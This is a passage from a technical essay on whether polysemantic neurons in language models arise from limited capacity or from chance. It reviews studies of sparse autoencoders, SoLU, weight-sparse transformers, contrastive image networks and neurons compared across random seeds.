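| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A dictionary with completely fixed directions did worse on some tests and explained only 58 percent of the variance. But it sometimes matched the ordinary dictionary on concept detection, probably because some of its tens of thousands of units fit any given concept by chance.

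Under the cosine limit of 0.8, a direction of length 1 can still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its start. If that component points toward a real feature, the direction's cosine with the feature can reach about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The nearly random units may therefore have learned quite a lot. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. Even that criticism undermines feature counts, because good scores don't show that each unit corresponds to one feature.

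### Residual stream and neurons

Features probably outnumber dimensions in the residual stream. At the model's input and output, there are certainly more token directions than dimensions, so features outnumber dimensions there unless tokens are not separate features. In the middle layers, the evidence is weaker but still favors a large number of features. Even if Claude 3 Sonnet were 10,000 dimensions wide, its features could fit without overlap only if more than 99.9 percent of the 11.7 million units in use were duplicates, mixtures or artifacts. The random baselines make errors on that scale conceivable, but it would be surprising if a model could tell so many people, places and subjects apart with so few features.

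The evidence that features outnumber feed-forward neurons is much weaker. These neurons have no equivalent of the token count, and the loss exponents concern other parts of the network. The one-layer model comes closest to direct evidence, but its eight features per neuron reflect the size of the dictionary the researchers chose to study. Features may well outnumber neurons in the layers of large models, but the measurements so far don't establish it.

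Crowding in the residual stream could also cause features to share neurons in a feed-forward layer that has enough neurons for all of them, as the narrow input did in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues. But in the most monosemantic of those networks, nearly every feature still had its own neuron. A crowded residual stream therefore makes polysemantic neurons more likely but doesn't rule out monosemantic ones.

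## What happens to sharing when language models are trained differently

Nobody can list a language model's features, but researchers can change how a model is trained and see how its neurons change. If changing only the training leaves far fewer polysemantic neurons at the same width and loss, the extra sharing came from chance, rotation or some other by-product of training. Jermyn and colleagues found this in toy networks when they changed only the learning rate.

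If the loss rises, the cause is harder to identify. The model may have had too few neurons for all its features and dropped some. But the intervention may also raise the loss by itself. For example, setting most of a model's weights to zero would probably raise the loss even if the model had enough neurons for all its features.

The two losses also have to be very close. Suppose a feature matters on one token in a million, where it raises the log-probability of the correct next token by 1. Dropping it adds a millionth to the average loss. Dropping 10,000 such features adds only 0.01, which is easy to overlook when comparing two training runs.

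### An activation function that rewards concentration

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the usual nonlinear function in a transformer's feed-forward layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. Barez and colleagues give the formula. If u is the list of values entering the layer's neurons, the activations are

u × softmax(u)

with the multiplication done separately for each neuron. The softmax turns a list into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest values get by far the largest shares.

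With inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first neuron's share is 0.87 and each of the others gets 0.04, so the activations are about 3.5 and 0.04. If the same total input is spread evenly across the four neurons, at 1.75 each, every activation is 0.44. A feature therefore has a stronger effect when it drives one neuron than when it drives several. This creates a pressure similar to that of an l1 penalty.

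SoLU increased the number of neurons that matched recognizable concepts. But many neurons with suppressed activations stayed polysemantic, representing many features at low strength. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, could then amplify these weak signals for later layers. Barez and colleagues suggest that constraining one part of a network may not remove the pressure on the network to compress information.

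This is some evidence for the capacity account, because if sharing were accidental, there would be no pressure during training to get around the obstacle. But it isn't strong evidence, since the suppressed neurons may have kept mixtures from early in training simply because nothing removed them.

### Transformers with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code with most weights throughout the network set to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and zeroed the rest, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

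The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to measure interpretability, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still perform the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One of its neurons detects an opening quote of either kind, and another distinguishes double quotes from single.

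The neurons in a small circuit are not necessarily monosemantic, since a neuron could do one job in the circuit's task and another elsewhere. Gao and colleagues checked nodes against the full training data and found that some, but not all, had a single meaning. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread across several nodes that also did other work, though much less so than in dense models.

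Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed total number of parameters, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. They improved both by enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to match a dense model's capability, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

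These results fit the capacity account, because the sparse models need many more neurons than dense models to reach the same loss. For the same reason, the results can't show that the dense model could have avoided sharing at its own width. The sparse models' higher loss at a fixed size doesn't settle the matter either, because they also have far fewer weights. Adler and Shavit's lower bound on computing with shared neurons comes from the number of bits in the weights, so a network that loses 99.9 percent of its weights can store far fewer computations, however many neurons it has.

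Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why some nodes remain polysemantic. A little superposition across small groups of nodes may be useful to any model, or the models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of dimensions while large sparse autoencoders have millions of units. Some of the remaining polysemanticity could also be due to chance. Sparse weights discourage a model from spreading a concept over many neurons, much as the l1 penalty does in the model of Lecomte and colleagues, and concepts that happen to share a neuron could still share it once each is represented by only a few neurons.

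They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, together with maps that translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's quote-type channel and translating the change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quote. The dense model therefore seems to represent quote type along some direction, even if no neuron carries it alone. That direction could overlap with others or simply be at an angle to the axes.

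A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), applies a similar test to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70M, a small dense language model used as a control. This extends the contrast between sparse and dense models, but the models again differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a shortage of neurons.

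### Few active neurons and wider layers

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) constrains activations by keeping only those of the K most active neurons in each feed-forward layer, with K set to 8 in the main model. The neurons score 0.866 on an automatic interpretability test, which measures how well a written description of a neuron predicts when the neuron is active.

That score is high, but it can't establish on its own that the neurons are monosemantic. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on sparse autoencoders, dictionary units that had barely moved from their random starting directions scored 0.87 on a similar test. The two tests may differ in their details, and the units came from another model, so this result doesn't show that the neurons are poorly specialized.

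Loss in this model follows a power law in the width and the number of active neurons, and a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. The problem again seems to be partly a shortage of neurons, but the limit on how many can be active also matters. If a token has 20 features and only 8 neurons can be active, the layer has to drop some features or combine several in one neuron, even if it has a million neurons to choose from.

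In the same study, the researchers knew what the model's neurons represented before compression, so they could trace how compression produced polysemanticity. The experiment shows that compressing a real language model can produce polysemantic neurons, though ordinary models may have become polysemantic in some other way.

*Learning from Emergence* (2023) cites evidence that, among ordinary models, monosemantic neurons are rarer in the larger ones. This is unexpected because, with a fixed set of features, chance collisions should become rarer as neurons are added. The finding makes more sense if larger models also represent many more features. The same paper proposes a method that suppresses monosemantic neurons during training, on the hypothesis that losing them helps a model perform well.

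Model families usually widen the residual stream and the feed-forward layers together, so comparisons of this kind change both at once. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies includes, would widen only the feed-forward layers of a dense model, hold the rest of the training fixed and count polysemantic neurons at each width.

### Rotated features in an image network

The clearest case of less sharing at nearly the same performance comes from vision. In contrastive learning, a network learns to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar vectors for different images. The loss depends only on the dot products between the vectors. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change these dot products, so the loss is no lower when features line up with the axes.

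Non-negative contrastive learning applies a ReLU to each vector before taking the dot products, so the entries cannot be negative. This rules out most rotations of the features, because they would produce negative entries.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared the two methods on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. They trained it without labels and then fitted a linear classifier to its output. To measure how specialized an output dimension is, they took the images that activate it and computed the share in the most common class among them. With 100 equally common classes, a dimension that responds to every image scores 1 percent.

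| Data set | Method | Accuracy (%) | Share from the most common class (%) | Accuracy with 90% label noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 66.8 | 1.0 | 34.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | Non-negative | 66.8 | 12.3 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 54.6 | 1.0 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-negative | 52.8 | 8.2 | 45.0 |

In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues reported ImageNet-100 accuracy of 66.7 percent for the non-negative version and 66.8 percent for the ordinary one, and a figure in the published paper still shows 66.7. The difference is smaller than the reported variation of 0.2 points. The dimensions became much more specialized without a measurable loss of accuracy, so most of the mixing in the ordinary network was probably unnecessary. The non-negativity constraint mainly removes the freedom to rotate, so rotated features are the most natural explanation for the mixing.

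Even a score of 12.3 percent is far from one class per dimension, although a dimension could represent something other than a class, such as a texture. Classification accuracy also differs from the loss the network was trained on. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, so some of the mixing there may have been useful, or the ReLU itself may have lowered accuracy.

The result does not transfer directly to language models. Their feed-forward layers already apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, so their features cannot rotate as freely as the image network's could. The residual stream is more like the image network, since little ties its features to the axes, but every layer of the model has to use it. Predicting the next token may also require many more features than sorting images into 100 classes, so a model that stopped rotating its features could still have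 more features than dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues note that language models lack a representation space comparable to that of vision models, so they tested a different method on Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with a sparse version of LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The sparse version better preserved the model's alignment while improving its performance on the new tasks, but they call this evidence preliminary. It concerns changes made during fine-tuning and doesn't show whether the model's existing features were rotated.

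### The same model from different seeds

Training the same model from several random seeds shows which neurons depend on the starting weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in another over 100 million tokens. They had to check every pair because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so the 17th neuron in one model need not correspond to the 17th in another.

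Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. In the smallest GPT-2, with its 36,864 feed-forward neurons, that would be roughly 370 to 1,840. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families. Some switched off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Others changed how certain the model was about the next token, or made a particular set of tokens more or less likely.

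The remaining 95 percent or more of neurons are not necessarily polysemantic by chance. Forced sharing and the angle of rotated features can also vary with the seed, and two seeds may learn somewhat different rare features with or without any sharing.

The correlation test makes polysemantic neurons look more dependent on the seed than their features are. Suppose features A, B and C are independent and have equal variance. If a neuron in one run responds to A and B, and a neuron in the other run responds to A and C, their activations have a correlation of 0.5. If each neuron responds to ten features and the two share only one, the correlation is 0.1. Both runs could therefore represent exactly the same features even though hardly any neuron has a close match.

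If chance collisions were the only reason neurons differ between runs, Gurnee and colleagues should have found more matches than they did. In the l1 model with as many neurons as features, about half of the features have their own neuron in any one run. About half of those also have their own neuron in a second run, so roughly a quarter of all neurons should have an exact match, apart from the sign. This is a loose comparison, because GPT-2 is a very different network and the number of matches depends on how a match is defined. But it suggests that something besides chance collisions makes neurons differ between runs.

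If two unrelated features interfere in several separately trained models, chance is a less likely explanation. *Signal in the Noise* uses sparse autoencoders to study such interference in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, two small models from different developers. Pairs of seemingly unrelated features interfered within the models, and some of these patterns appeared in both. Interventions based on the shared patterns also worked on other models.

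Independent accidents would rarely produce such a match. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs, so if 1,000 random pairs interfered in each model, two models would have an average of 0.02 interfering pairs in common. A pattern that recurs probably has a common cause in the text, or the features are related in a way that their descriptions miss, such as a shared word form. The result is only indirect evidence against chance collisions, because interference between dictionary units isn't quite the same as two features sharing a neuron.

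*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained in the same way from different seeds. Maps of the patterns in their input had very similar overall shapes, but one part, which the paper calls the spacing fin, developed differently across runs. Similarly, the data could determine which features a model learns while the seed determines which neurons represent them.

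### Following neurons through training

The two accounts also suggest that sharing changes differently during training. In the l1 model, sharing declines as each feature goes from using all the neurons to using one. In a crowded network, sharing could instead increase. If the network learns frequent features first, it may at first have a neuron for each, and only need to share neurons when it learns the rarer ones.

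*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons, which have close counterparts in the other models, appeared early, and their number grew steadily, especially in the deeper layers. More than 80 percent of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them clearly increased the loss, so the models use them. The chance account requires neurons to settle early and keep their roles, and these neurons mostly did. But the capacity account also allows neurons to settle early, and neurons that recur across seeds are the least likely to be products of chance.

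Other studies follow single neurons. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) uses checkpoints of Pythia-70M to measure how well a neuron that responds to German text identifies German over training, and how much the model depends on it. *TopK Language Models* (2025) tracks hidden dimensions in a 24-layer model that keeps only its largest activations, and finds one that came to respond selectively to the word "work" in nearly every layer.

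Researchers chose these neurons because each had ended up with one clear role, so their histories show how specialization happens but reveal little about polysemantic neurons. For a more direct test, researchers could use the same checkpoints to check whether a neuron that ends up with two known features was already the neuron most strongly tied to both at the start. A positive result would show that the starting weights influenced the pairing, though the same result might also appear in a crowded layer.

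### What could take the place of the l1 penalty

Developers rarely train language models with an l1 penalty, so chance collisions can occur there only if something else concentrates each feature on a few neurons. The best-supported candidate is the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tests whether features line up with neurons in the early layers of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. It compares classifiers that detect compound words, pairs such as "social security" that mean something together. Classifiers that used a limited number of neurons generally did better than those that used the same number of random mixtures of neurons. If features lay at random angles to the neuron axes, both kinds should have done about equally well, so something in the model ties features to neurons, at least partly.

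Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. When a model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate steps. This is good evidence of concentration without an l1 penalty. But it doesn't show that each feature has its own neuron, because a single task used about 100 neurons, and each of them may do unrelated work in other tasks.

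The same nonlinear function, a GELU in most of these models, also removes most of each neuron's negative output. Two features are therefore less likely to share a neuron harmlessly by using opposite signs, as they can in the l1 model. Features that share a neuron by chance in a language model are probably ones that rarely occur in the same context.

Layer normalization is unlikely to make features use fewer neurons. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their spread and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Only the learned factors treat each axis separately, and no step favors features that use few neurons. In SoLU models, layer normalization encouraged sharing by making weak, shared activations useful again.

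Dropout seems to be the wrong kind of pressure to cause collisions. Under Poole and colleagues' formula, it gives no advantage to a feature that uses a single neuron, and when there are spare neurons it favors spreading each feature over several. This spreading can make features overlap, but not in the same way as a collision.

Gao and colleagues used a common variant of the Adam optimizer, whose effect on sharing is harder to judge. Adam scales each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so it treats the axes differently from other directions. This gives a layer a privileged basis but does not necessarily concentrate features. Suppose two weights of 0.3 and 0.1 both need to grow. In the l1 model, the feature benefit alone would keep their ratio at three to one under ordinary gradient descent. Adam would increase both by about the same amount, perhaps to 0.4 and 0.2,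 so the smaller weight would catch up in relative terms. This argument is based only on the update rule, and testing it would require an experiment that changes nothing but the optimizer.

Models built to be interpretable come closest to the conditions for chance sharing, because sparse weights and a limit on active neurons both push each feature onto few neurons. If collisions cause the polysemanticity that remains in these models, it should fall by about half each time the layers double in width while the number of features stays the same. The models from Gao and colleagues and from *Sparse Transformer* are publicly available, so others could look for this pattern.
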